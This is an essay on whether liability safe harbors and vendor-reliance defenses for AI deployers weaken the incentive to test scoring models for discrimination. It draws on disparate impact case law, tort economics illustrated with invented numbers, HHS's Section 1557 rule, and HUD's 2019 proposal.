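# Liability Safe Harbors for AI Deployers and Whether They Reward Opacity Upstream

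## How discrimination law divides the burden of proof, and where AI vendors fit

Liability safe harbors for AI deployers are legal rules that protect an organisation when an AI model that it uses, but did not build, causes harm. In a typical dispute, an employer rejects a job applicant after another company's model scores the application. The employer is the *deployer* because it uses a model to make or inform decisions about people, as landlords, lenders and hospitals also do. The company that built the model is the *developer*, or vendor. If the rejection was unlawful, a court has to decide which of the two companies is liable.

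Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, is a real applicant of this kind. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened candidates on a platform from one vendor, Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

Under American discrimination law, a plaintiff can challenge a rejection without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. This kind of claim, called *disparate impact*, starts from a practice's unequal effects on a protected group, such as a race or a sex, whereas a disparate treatment claim requires proof of a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact is the natural theory for challenging a scoring model because there is often no person whose motive a plaintiff could prove.

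### Where disparate impact comes from

The theory began with a case about off-the-shelf tests. Duke Power, an electricity company, ran a plant in North Carolina where it had openly confined Black workers to the lowest-paid department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day, the company began requiring new hires in any better-paid department to pass two professionally prepared aptitude tests. One was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which purports to measure general intelligence. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a test battery that included both tests.

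In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer shows that they relate to the job. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted its requirements "without meaningful study", on a general judgment that they would improve the workforce, and its good intentions did not excuse them.

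*Griggs* also contains an early version of the argument that AI deployers now make. Duke Power cited a clause in Title VII that permits "any professionally developed ability test", provided that the employer does not design, intend or use it to discriminate. In 1964, Senator Case objected that a first draft of the clause would protect any test, good or bad, "so long as it was professionally designed". The Senate voted that draft down and adopted a substitute two days later. The Supreme Court read the substitute to cover only job-related tests, and relied on guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. Under those guidelines, a test maker's claim to expertise does not, "without more", justify an employer's use of the test. An employer that bought a test therefore still had to show that it was job-related.

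Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which concerned a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. The company had used the Wonderlic test since 1963, with the national norm score of 18 as its cut-off, and had never checked whether the score was related to its own jobs. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study comparing the test scores of 105 employees with their supervisors' rankings of them. Plant officials then ran the study without him.

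The Court found four defects in the study. The results were uneven, with one of the tests predicting the rankings in only three of eight lines of work. Nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had applied. The study looked at higher-level jobs, while the company used the tests to screen people for entry-level ones. And it covered experienced, almost entirely white workers, while the test takers would be younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. The justices added that courts should take great care in examining a study so closely controlled by an interested party.

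Albemarle examined its tests because it had been sued. This supports using liability to make companies examine their tests, but it also shows how the need for a particular answer by a particular date can shape the examination. The Court held that the absence of bad faith is not a sufficient reason to deny workers back pay, so an honest failure to examine the tests did not excuse the company from paying.

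In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that employers no longer had to prove their business justification for a practice. They only had to produce some evidence of one, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the justification failed. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overturned that part of the ruling, as HR-Guide's *EEO* notes. The Act also wrote disparate impact theory into statute, where before it had existed "only as a matter of judicial interpretation" (Didech, 2022, *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*). Once the plaintiff has shown that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to *The Roots of Disparate Impact*.

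The U.S. Supreme Court did not recognize disparate impact claims in housing until 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* A Texas non-profit had sued the state agency that hands out tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that it approved too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Five of the nine justices held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but only if the plaintiff can point to a policy of the defendant's that causes the statistical gap. This "robust causality requirement" was meant to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. The majority also feared that looser standards would push landlords and agencies towards racial quotas. Justice Thomas, in dissent, rejected the whole line of disparate impact cases and argued that the EEOC, not Congress,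 had invented the theory. That objection carries less weight for Title VII now that Congress has written disparate impact into the statute.

Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that the causality requirement has made housing claims harder to establish and has led courts to judge disparities without regard to the history of segregation. A scoring model can make the requirement easier or harder for a plaintiff to meet. The Court doubted that a developer's one-time decision about where to build is a policy, whereas a model that applies the same rule to every applicant looks very much like one. But a landlord can reply that the vendor's model caused the disparity, not anything the landlord did. The obvious answer is that relying on the score was the landlord's policy, and much of the argument over vendor defenses depends on whether one accepts that answer.

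### The three steps, applied to a bought model

Courts handle discrimination cases by *burden-shifting*, in which the duty to prove passes between plaintiff and defendant as each meets its part. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer interviews only those who pass screening by a model it bought. The model passes 60 people from one group and 36 from the other.

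**Disparity and cause.** The plaintiff goes first. The selection rates are 60% and 36%, a ratio of 0.6. The usual yardstick is the four-fifths guideline in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To meet it here, 48 people from the second group would have had to pass. The guideline is a rule of thumb that ignores sample size. If 3 of 5 people pass in one group and 2 of 5 in the other, the ratio is 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one in the example only about once in a thousand tries.

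An employer cannot defend a discriminatory test by showing that its overall selection process produced a balanced workforce. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this "bottom line" defense in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), and an employer therefore cannot use it to defend a screening tool bought from a vendor.

At this point the plaintiff bears the burden of proof but has almost none of the evidence. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection. The employer knows who passed, but may not have recorded which group each person belongs to. The developer may hold scores from many customers, which would reveal a pattern that no single employer can see. A plaintiff can demand these records in discovery, but under *Inclusive Communities* a court can dismiss the case before then if the complaint lacks facts that connect the policy to the disparity. In employment cases, the 1991 Act eases the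 plaintiff's burden somewhat. If the plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, so the plaintiff need not identify which of a model's inputs caused the disparity.

**Business justification.** The employer must now prove that the score relates to the job. Under *Albemarle*, it must show by professionally acceptable methods that the test predicts or significantly correlates with important elements of the work. If the employer bought the model, neither it nor the developer can easily do this alone. The developer knows what it trained the model to predict and on whose records, while the employer knows only how the people it hired performed. In the example, 104 of the 200 applicants never got an interview, and nobody has data on how they would have performed. A validation study from the vendor's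 other customers may not be enough either, because the guidelines in *Albemarle* let an employer apply the results to an unstudied job only if there are "no significant differences" between the jobs, which someone has to check.

**Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity (and, under Title VII, that the employer refuses to adopt it). Suppose the model gives weight to the distance between home and workplace. A version retrained without that input predicts performance equally well and passes 58 and 50 people from the two groups, a ratio of 0.86. That is a strong case, but someone has to retrain and run the model to make it. The developer could do this in the ordinary course of its work, whereas the plaintiff cannot without the model and the data, and most employers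 could not either.

The outcome of the Texas litigation depended on who carried this last burden. The trial judge required the state agency to prove that no better alternative existed, and the agency lost because it could not. The appeals court reversed because the federal housing department's rule put that burden on the plaintiff.

If nobody has tested a model, the party with the burden of proof loses for lack of evidence. Under current Title VII, the applicant bears that burden on whether the model produces disparities and whether a better version exists, and the employer bears it on whether the model works. A rule that excuses the deployer removes the employer's risk of losing for lack of evidence that the model works, unless the rule imposes another duty instead.

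### Who still enforces these rules

Until 2025, federal agencies brought or supported many disparate-impact cases. That changed with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which President Trump signed on April 23 of that year. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement under Title VII and other laws a low priority, and must review pending cases within 45 days and existing consent judgments within 90. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, reads the instruction on consent judgments as a push to have courts lift them.

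The order rests on a poor description of the three steps, which is that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. A ratio of 0.6 satisfies only part of the first step, and the employer can still justify the practice. The order's other objection is that fear of lawsuits leads companies to balance their numbers by race. This is harder to dismiss, because the majority in *Inclusive Communities* shared the worry.

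A president cannot repeal a statute, and the order's terms require agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law. Title VII's disparate-impact provision remains in force. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds, but Chang points out that this did not affect Title VII claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own regulations, but according to Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026), liability under the Fair Housing Act itself would survive. Credit has separate rules, which changed in 2026.

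Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue, as can states under their own laws, although the order tells the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override such state laws. Applicants also lost a source of help in January 2025, some months before the order, when the EEOC removed its guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI selection tools, *Title VII and AI* (2023), from its website. Applicants, who have the least evidence, now more often have to start a case alone.

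### Four kinds of protection for a defendant

Writers on AI liability often use "safe harbor" for any rule that favours the deployer. These rules differ in important ways, as the employer in the example shows.

A *safe harbor* shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. If a statute offered one to employers who commission a yearly audit, this employer would end the claim by producing its audit report, even though the ratio was still 0.6. A *rebuttable presumption* is weaker, because the court must draw a conclusion from certain facts only until the other side disproves it. Given the same report, the court would have to presume that the employer took reasonable care, but the applicant could still win by proving that managers had read the report and ignored it. An *affirmative defense* is a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must prove. Business necessity under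 Title VII works much like this, since an employer that offers no proof loses.

A *vendor-reliance defense* excuses a deployer on the ground that it used a third party's model as intended and did not control how the model works. A legislature or agency can write this excuse as a safe harbor, a presumption or an affirmative defense, with or without conditions. An employer might have to show that it asked for test results before it bought the model, or it might have to show nothing beyond the purchase contract. Only the second rule resembles the draft that the Senate voted down in 1964.

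Congress has written outright exemptions before. Since 1988, landlords have been allowed to turn away people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, whatever the racial effect. Agencies have been more reluctant. In a later proposal, HUD (2019), the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development said it had refused insurers' requests for safe harbors in 2016 because it could not define one precisely enough to avoid disputes over its scope. Vendor defenses have the same problem. Lawyers can argue for years over phrases like "used as intended" and "did not control", so a defense meant to save deployers the cost of litigation may instead lead to litigation over what the defense covers.

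### Three kinds of opacity

Critics say that vendor-reliance defenses reward *opacity*, a lack of knowledge about a model, which can have different causes. A model is *unexamined* if nobody has tested it. Duke Power's tests were opaque in this sense, even though anyone could read the questions. Knowledge is *withheld* if the developer has it but doesn't share it. Drawing on the allegations in Mobley's complaint, Chang describes employers who cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary decision rules. Opacity is *technical* if nobody can explain why the model gave an applicant a particular score, even when the developer is willing to show everything. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can explain such scores.

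Law is most effective against the failure to examine models, because testing is a choice and a company that would lose in court without a test has a reason to run one. Law can also bring out withheld knowledge through disclosure duties, court orders, or deployers who face liability themselves and so refuse to sign contracts until they have seen the test results. It can do less about technical opacity, because no statute can compel an explanation that researchers do not have. At most, it can make simpler models more attractive to buyers or interpretability research more valuable to sellers, and neither effect is likely to be quick.

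Technical opacity also matters less in a disparate impact case than one might expect. The ratio of 0.6 comes from counting who passed. The *Albemarle* standard for justification depends on prediction and correlation, so a model that nobody can explain could meet it. An *audit*, a structured test of a model's behaviour or effects, can supply both kinds of evidence without examining the model's internal workings. Explanation helps most in the search for an alternative, because knowing which input drives the gap saves time. When a deployer pleads that its model is a black box, the reason may be that nobody has measured its effects, rather than that the model is impossible to understand.

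There is still a reasonable argument for excusing the deployer. A landlord with twelve flats cannot retrain a scoring model, while the developer can test it once on behalf of every customer. The Supreme Court has also supported the principle that defendants should not be liable for disparities they did not create. But excusing the deployer does not by itself make the developer responsible, so each such rule should be judged by whether it leaves anyone with a reason to check for disparities. Under *Griggs* the employer had a reason, because it had to show that the test worked. A developer has one if rejected applicants can sue it or if its customers insist on seeing test results, and customers who are protected from suit have less reason to insist.

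## How a defense for deployers changes the incentive to test

A company that buys an AI model has a financial reason to test it if ignorance would cost more than the test. Economists have long studied this kind of choice as an accident problem, in which an injurer can spend money to make harm less likely. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard model. Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer always pays for the harm, so it bears this total itself and chooses that level of care. An injurer that never pays for harm bears only x, so it minimizes its costs by spending nothing on care.

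The negligence rule falls between these two and works much like a safe harbor. The injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. If the court sets that standard at the best level of care, the injurer will meet it exactly, because spending less leaves it liable and spending more gains it nothing. A rule can therefore excuse a party from liability without destroying its incentive to take care, as long as the excuse depends on taking care.

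Under strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the injurer took. Negligence also fails to reach conduct that courts find hard to include in the standard of care. Shavell's examples are how often a party engages in the risky activity and how much research it does. A defense that a deployer earns with a yearly audit would likewise give the deployer no reason to use the model on fewer people or to pay for research into why the model scores them as it does.

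Testing is a form of care that produces information, and it prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed this kind of care separately. A party that bears the whole loss gathers information whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of gathering it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an employer has bought a screening model and doesn't know whether it is biased. In this illustration, an audit costs $40,000, the model has a 30% chance of being biased, and a fix costs $100,000. If the employer uses a biased model without fixing it, its expected liability is $300,000.

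If the employer doesn't audit, its expected cost is 0.3 × 300 = 90. If it does, it pays 40 for the audit and has a 0.3 chance of paying another 100 for the fix, so its expected cost is 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 70. The employer therefore audits. The audit is worth the chance of finding bias times the saving from fixing it, 0.3 × (300 − 100) = 60, and the employer will pay for any audit that costs less than that.

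| Rule | Expected cost without an audit | Lowest expected cost with an audit | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90 | 70 | Audits and fixes |
| Unconditional vendor reliance | 0 | 40 | Neither |
| Defense for deployers that tested | 90 | 40 | Audits, but need not fix |
| Defense for deployers that tested and fixed | 90 | 70 | Audits and fixes |
| No defense, half the enforcement | 45 | 70 | Neither |

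An unconditional vendor-reliance defense removes the 90, so the audit becomes a pure expense. Auditing pays again if the defense is open only to deployers that tested. But if the audit alone earns the protection, the employer's cheapest option is to spend 40 on the audit, file the report and keep using a biased model. The employer repairs the model only if the defense also depends on what it did with the result.

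The last row of the table has no safe harbor. If enforcement halves, expected liability for an unfixed model falls to 150, the audit is worth only 0.3 × (150 − 100) = 15, and the employer stops testing. The audit pays only while expected liability stays above about 233, so even a 23% fall would end testing. This matters for critics of safe harbors because federal agencies have already cut back disparate-impact enforcement, and some deployers may now have little reason to test, whatever legal defenses they have. The textbook remedy is to raise damages. Shavell notes that if injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm h they cause, damages of h/q restore the incentive, so if enforcement halves, damages would have to double.

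The example is simplified. It assumes that an audit always finds the bias, that a fix always works and that a plaintiff can't use a bad result as evidence. In practice, fear that a plaintiff could use the result may deter companies from testing. The example also assumes that the employer can estimate its liability, but many employers have never faced such a claim.

### Adding the developer

Now suppose the developer has sold the same model to 50 employers. It can audit and fix the model once, at an expected cost of 70. If each employer did the work separately, the total would be 3,500. The table shows who has a reason to test, depending on which parties the law holds liable. Where both are liable, they split the cost evenly.

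| | Developer liable | Developer excused |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployer liable** | The developer tests: 70 against an expected 2,250. A deployer doesn't test separately, since its own share is only 45. | Each deployer tests (70 against 90) or pays the developer for a tested model. |
| **Deployer excused** | The developer tests: 70 against an expected 4,500. | Nobody tests, because ignorance costs both parties nothing. |

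The incentive to test disappears completely only when the law excuses both the developer and the deployer. In the top right cell, the developer has no liability, but its customers would each pay up to 70 to avoid doing the testing themselves. Testing costs the developer 1.4 per customer, so a wide range of prices would benefit both sides. Deployer liability can therefore fund upstream testing even when the developer isn't liable.

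That deal depends on the buyer being able to tell a tested model from an untested one. If the buyer can't, a developer that skips the audit can charge the same price as one that ran it. Opacity therefore weakens the incentive to test in the top right cell, an effect the arithmetic leaves out.

The bottom left cell has a different weakness. A start-up can't lose more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If the developer has assets of 200, its expected loss from an unfixed model is at most 0.3 × 200 = 60, less than the 70 it would spend on auditing and fixing. It therefore skips the audit, and if the law has excused its customers, nobody else runs one. One response Shavell lists is vicarious liability, which makes a party pay for harm caused by another party it has some control over. A deployer has some control over the developer because it chooses which one to buy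 from.

Dividing liability can also weaken it. In the top left cell, the deployer's half share is too small to justify its own audit, which is a problem if the bias arises from something only the deployer can see, such as its cut-off score or applicant pool. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, in *The Economics of Tort Law*, stress that tort liability cannot give every party to an accident perfect incentives, so lawmakers have to choose among imperfect rules. The table shows one cell to avoid but not which rule is best.

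### The case for safe harbors

The argument for excusing deployers starts with the gap between 70 and 3,500. According to FindLaw's summary, Calabresi argued in 1970 that tort law, justice aside, should minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them and administering the system. By that standard, fifty audits of one model are wasteful. A clinic or small landlord may also have no one on staff who could read an audit report, let alone commission one.

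Liability can also keep a useful tool off the market. Suppose the model saves each employer 60 compared with reading applications by hand. An employer that must spend 70 to use it safely will go without. If all 50 employers do this, they forgo 3,000 in savings because nobody arranged to spend the 70 once for all of them. A developer could still sell the model if it could prove it had done the work, but a new firm without a reputation may find that hard.

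Uncertainty about verdicts makes the problem worse. Courts sometimes misjudge how much care a defendant took or set the standard too high, and Shavell notes that such errors can lead parties to take excessive care. A hospital that has tested its model properly may still abandon it for fear of a bad verdict. A clear safe harbor, which protects deployers that complete a listed set of tests, removes that fear. Litigation is also an expensive way to create incentives. By the estimates Shavell cites, each dollar that reaches a victim costs a dollar or more to administer.

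The argument I find hardest for critics to answer concerns who knows about the harm.

Liability works well when victims can tell that someone has injured them, but a rejected applicant usually can't. Shavell considers regulation better when the state must work to discover the harm. A statute that requires an audit and offers protection in return ensures that a test takes place, while giving up a lawsuit that was unlikely anyway. Such a bargain could increase testing in the last row of the first table, where weak enforcement had already ended it, provided that the law requires the audit or makes the protection worth its cost.

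Each of these arguments supports a safe harbor with a condition attached, either a duty on the developer or a test by the deployer. None supports the bottom right cell of the table. The argument that developers can test more cheaply is a reason to put liability on them.

### A health rule that keeps the deployer liable

American health regulation takes the opposite approach to a vendor-reliance defense. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from paper flowcharts to AI models. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the rule in 2022, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they did not develop but might be liable for decisions they made in reliance on them (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026,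 *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*).

The text in the eCFR prohibits a provider from discriminating through its use of such tools. The provider also has an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination. The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties in May 2025.

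*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to providers from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives the fullest account of "reasonable efforts." The office would judge each case separately and expect more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. This partly answers the complaint about small deployers without exempting them.

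Two of the office's other factors resemble a vendor-reliance defense: whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended or customized it, and whether the developer had told the provider about potential discrimination. The second factor by itself would favor a hospital that never asked, but the office would also consider whether the provider has a process for evaluating its tools. The office suggests that purchasing staff ask vendors for a list of inputs and prefer vendors who supply one. If a vendor won't, the provider's IT staff can test whether the output changes with a patient's recorded race.

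One of the office's examples is an equation for estimating kidney function that gives different results depending on whether the doctor selects "Black" or "non-Black". The adjustment led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital could mitigate the risk by switching to a version without the race input.

That example suits the rule unusually well because the race input is visible. The duty to identify tools covers only those that take a protected trait as an input. A model can perform worse for Black patients without using race, and Luan and colleagues say it is unsettled how far the general ban covers such gaps. A hospital could therefore meet the identification duty by reading a list of inputs, without measuring how the remaining tools perform for different patients.

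The regulation is still in force. A Mississippi federal court struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in effect. A separate HHS rule, described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), ended the department's use of disparate impact under Title VI. Because Section 1557 borrows Title VI's enforcement mechanisms, federal action over unintended racial disparities is probably less likely than it was.

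Testing may also have become more expensive for hospitals. Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that HHS sought to cut compliance costs in its HTI-5 rule on health software by no longer requiring developers to provide model cards, which are standard summaries of a predictive model. Epic, a large supplier of health records software, has promised to keep providing documentation, according to Yesil, but smaller developers need not. In the illustration, the deployer stops auditing once an audit costs more than 60. Withdrawing information that buyers relied on can raise the cost above that without changing who is liable. Olsen (2026) reported in June, in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, that the health sector had already asked HHS for help in evaluating AI tools.

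### What liability for the user does to the design

Luan, Singh and Dai ask whether holding the physician liable affects the company that designs the AI. Their paper, forthcoming in *Management Science*, uses a two-stage mathematical model. First, a firm chooses how accurate its AI will be for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for which data are scarcer. Then a physician choosing between two treatments decides in each case whether to consult the AI.

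The physician consults the AI only when she is unsure, because otherwise its answer would not change her decision. Each use costs the patient money or causes unease, and it earns the physician a payment and the firm a fee. If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and she follows a wrong recommendation for one of those patients, she bears a liability cost. She does not bear this cost if the AI is equally accurate for both groups. In her calculation, the liability cost is multiplied by the AI's error rate, so a more accurate AI also lowers her legal risk.

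Liability then discourages the physician from using the AI for disadvantaged patients, but it also encourages the firm to improve accuracy for them to win back the lost fees. The results below apply the paper's formulas to one set of invented values. The groups are of equal size, and the cost coefficient for accuracy is 1 for the advantaged group and 2.2 for the disadvantaged group. The right treatment is worth 1, the firm's fee is 0.4, the patient's cost is 0.25 and the physician's payment is 0.21. The physician gives her own interests the same weight as the patient's.

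| Liability for a wrong answer | Accuracy, advantaged / disadvantaged | Share of cases with AI, advantaged / disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% / 68% | 72% / 28% |
| 0.13 | 90% / 71% | 72% / 25% |
| 0.14 or more | 75% / 75% | 42% / 42% |

At first, rising liability makes the AI slightly more accurate for disadvantaged patients, but the physician uses it less for them. Beyond a threshold, the firm prefers to sell a model that is equally accurate across patient groups, and use for disadvantaged patients jumps. Luan and colleagues call this effect non-monotone because use falls and then rises as liability increases. With some other parameter values, use begins to recover before the firm switches models. With a high enough fee, use rises from the start because the firm responds so strongly to liability.

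The first two rows support the warning that liability drives providers away from helpful tools. They also show a legal trap, because a physician who openly withheld the AI from patients because of their race would be committing disparate treatment. Luan and colleagues expect the effect to appear where outsiders can hardly audit it, such as in how readily a doctor turns to the tool. The third row supports the opposing view, since liability that falls only on the user has changed the product. It also shows why weak enforcement matters, since halving a liability of 0.14 would return the firm to the unequal design.

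The paper's most provocative result is that requiring equal accuracy can hurt both groups. Suppose a regulator imposed this requirement when liability was zero, moving the firm from the first row to the third. Advantaged patients would lose because the tool's accuracy for them would fall by 15 points. Accuracy for disadvantaged patients would rise by only 7 points, to 75%, and at that level using the tool still leaves them worse off than not using it. They would lose overall because the physician would use it on 42% of them instead of 28%.

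This argument against equal-accuracy rules is weaker than it first appears. When liability is near zero, the formulas imply that a mandate harms disadvantaged patients as a group only if the tool was already leaving them worse off than no tool at all. The physician uses it because she is paid to, and that payment mostly explains the result. Luan and colleagues find that disadvantaged patients gain from the mandate if using AI costs the physician something instead of earning her a payment, and they recommend pairing accuracy standards with changes in reimbursement.

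A more important limit for the question of opacity is that the model assumes the physician knows exactly how accurate the AI is for each group. Luan and colleagues justify this by saying that she can learn it from validation results or experience. Nobody in the model has to pay for an audit, and the firm can't hide a bad result. The paper therefore examines what happens when there is no opacity, not whether liability reduces it.

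The encouraging part of the result also depends on this assumption. The firm improves its AI because the physician notices the improvement and uses the tool more. If she couldn't observe accuracy, a better model would earn no more fees than a worse one, so the firm would have little reason to invest. She would still fear liability and might still avoid the tool. Deployer liability could then reduce use without improving the design. Because someone has to make accuracy visible, the loss of model cards may matter as much as the level of liability.

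### The argument for holding both liable

While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argued that the deployer, as the last company in contact with the user, may have neither the knowledge nor the power to offer a remedy. A company that builds a search tool on another firm's language model can't retrain that model when it produces a libel.

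One proposed "liability matrix" allocates responsibility by the source of the problem and by how often the system changes. It would make the developer liable for data problems that arise independently of what developers or users do, as when the world changes and old training data no longer describe it. For problems caused by people's strategic behaviour, such as feeding the system false data, it would make the deployer liable if the system is deployed once and left alone, and both parties liable if it keeps learning from use.

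Their simplest case is a parking garage with a camera that reads license plates. If the country adopts a new plate design, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage operator should bear the loss. For a chatbot that continually takes in user data, neither the developer nor the deployer can prevent manipulation alone, and joint liability gives them a reason to cooperate.

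The matrix has no cell in which both parties escape liability, which agrees with the arithmetic above. However, Kretschmer and colleagues only propose the matrix and don't test it against cases. It would also be awkward to apply to discrimination. Bias in a hiring model may come from the developer's old data, the employer's cut-off score or both, and a rejected applicant can't find out which. If the applicant had to identify the source before knowing whom to sue, the matrix would add another burden of proof. Joint liability avoids this by letting the two companies argue about the source between themselves.

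Kretschmer and colleagues add two conditions. Developers of systems that keep changing must not be able to use contracts to shift their duty to correct unlawful results onto customers. And developers should escape liability only if they have sufficiently disclosed their inputs, such as the data. The second condition protects developers in exchange for releasing information they hold, whereas a vendor-reliance defense protects a party for not having it. But a developer could publish a full description of its training data without ever testing whom the model rejects, and any bias would remain until a customer or a plaintiff paid to look for it.

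## The 2019 federal proposal to excuse landlords and lenders who rely on a vendor's model

In August 2019, HUD proposed to let landlords and lenders defeat a disparate impact claim by showing that another company was responsible for the model they used. HUD dropped this defense a year later, before any court could apply it. Because HUD published the full text and its reasons, the proposal is one of the clearest vendor-reliance defenses drafted so far.

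The proposal would have replaced 24 CFR 100.500, the 2013 regulation in which HUD wrote the three-step test into its housing rules. At the second step, a defendant had to prove, with evidence that was not hypothetical or speculative, that its practice was necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. The regulation had no special rules for models, so a landlord who rejected applicants because of a vendor's score had to justify the score like any other practice.

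HUD reopened its disparate-impact rule to public comment in 2018, three years after *Inclusive Communities*, and received 1,923 comments. Companies in real estate, credit and insurance asked for exemptions for underwriting and risk-based pricing. They argued that a provider should not be liable for disparities it neither created nor intended, and that renters and insurance customers would end up paying for compliance. Some commenters wanted a safe harbor for algorithmic models in particular.

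### Three defenses for users of algorithms

The new defenses, in proposed 24 CFR 100.500(c)(2), applied whenever a plaintiff blamed a disparity on a model that the landlord or lender used, for example a "risk assessment algorithm". A defendant needed to establish only one of the three.

Under the *proxy defense* in (c)(2)(i), the defendant had to disclose the model's material inputs and show that none was a substitute or "close proxy" for a protected class. It also had to show that the model predicted credit risk or something similarly valid.

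The *vendor-reliance defense* in (c)(2)(ii) would have required a defendant to show that a "recognized third party that determines industry standards" produced, maintained or distributed the model. The defendant would also have had to show that it had not determined the model's inputs and methods, and that it was using the model as the third party intended.

The *outside-review defense* in (c)(2)(iii) required an "objective and unbiased neutral third party" to have analyzed the model and found that it was empirically derived and statistically sound, predicted accurately, and used no close proxies.

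| Defense | Who examines the model | Must it predict risk? | Must someone rule out proxies? | Must someone compare results by group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vendor reliance | Nobody | No | No | No |
| Outside review | A neutral third party | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is odd for a law about effects, because a reviewer could have approved a model without counting how many people in each group it rejected. The outside-review defense would have given companies a reason to pay for an audit, but the audit could have covered only the model's inputs and the accuracy of its predictions.

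A defendant could raise any of these defenses in a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiff had seen its records. If the case went further, each was a "complete defense", so a landlord who proved one would win even if the plaintiff had shown a large disparity and found a fairer model that worked equally well.

HUD denied that it was creating "a special exemption for parties who use algorithmic models". In its view, a successful defense showed that the defendant's use of the model had not caused the disparity. That reasoning is intelligible for the proxy defense but fits vendor reliance poorly, because a score that a landlord uses to reject applicants affects them the same way whoever built the model.

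### What the landlord had to show, and what it could ignore

A landlord could have proved most of the defense with documents from the purchase, such as a contract showing who supplied the model and a user manual showing how the vendor meant customers to use it. The landlord would not have needed to know what went into the score. HUD accepted that a defendant "may not even have access to the factors themselves", and gave this as a reason for the defense. The landlord also would not have needed to show that the score predicted anything, so a score with no relation to rent payments could have qualified if its vendor set the industry's standards.

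The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that the defense would protect even a landlord who knew the model had a discriminatory effect. The text had no exception for such knowledge. A plaintiff could still have sued for intentional discrimination, but would have had to prove a motive.

Two of the conditions could have discouraged landlords and lenders from fixing a vendor's model, because they were safest if they changed nothing. Suppose a lender tests a model, finds a disparity and persuades the vendor to drop an input. Because the lender has helped determine the inputs, a plaintiff can argue that it has forfeited the defense. A landlord who loosens the vendor's recommended cut-off score may no longer be using the model as intended. HUD expected plaintiffs to make this kind of argument, since they could rebut the defense by challenging the defendant's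 "unique use or misuse" of the model.

The main limit on the defense was the phrase about industry standards, which HUD did not define. A mortgage lender that used a dominant credit score could probably have met it. But if twenty companies sold tenant-screening models, each with its own inputs, and none of them set the standard, then on a strict reading the defense would protect nobody in that market. This partly answers EFF's warning that the defense would apply in many cases because most defendants use someone else's model.

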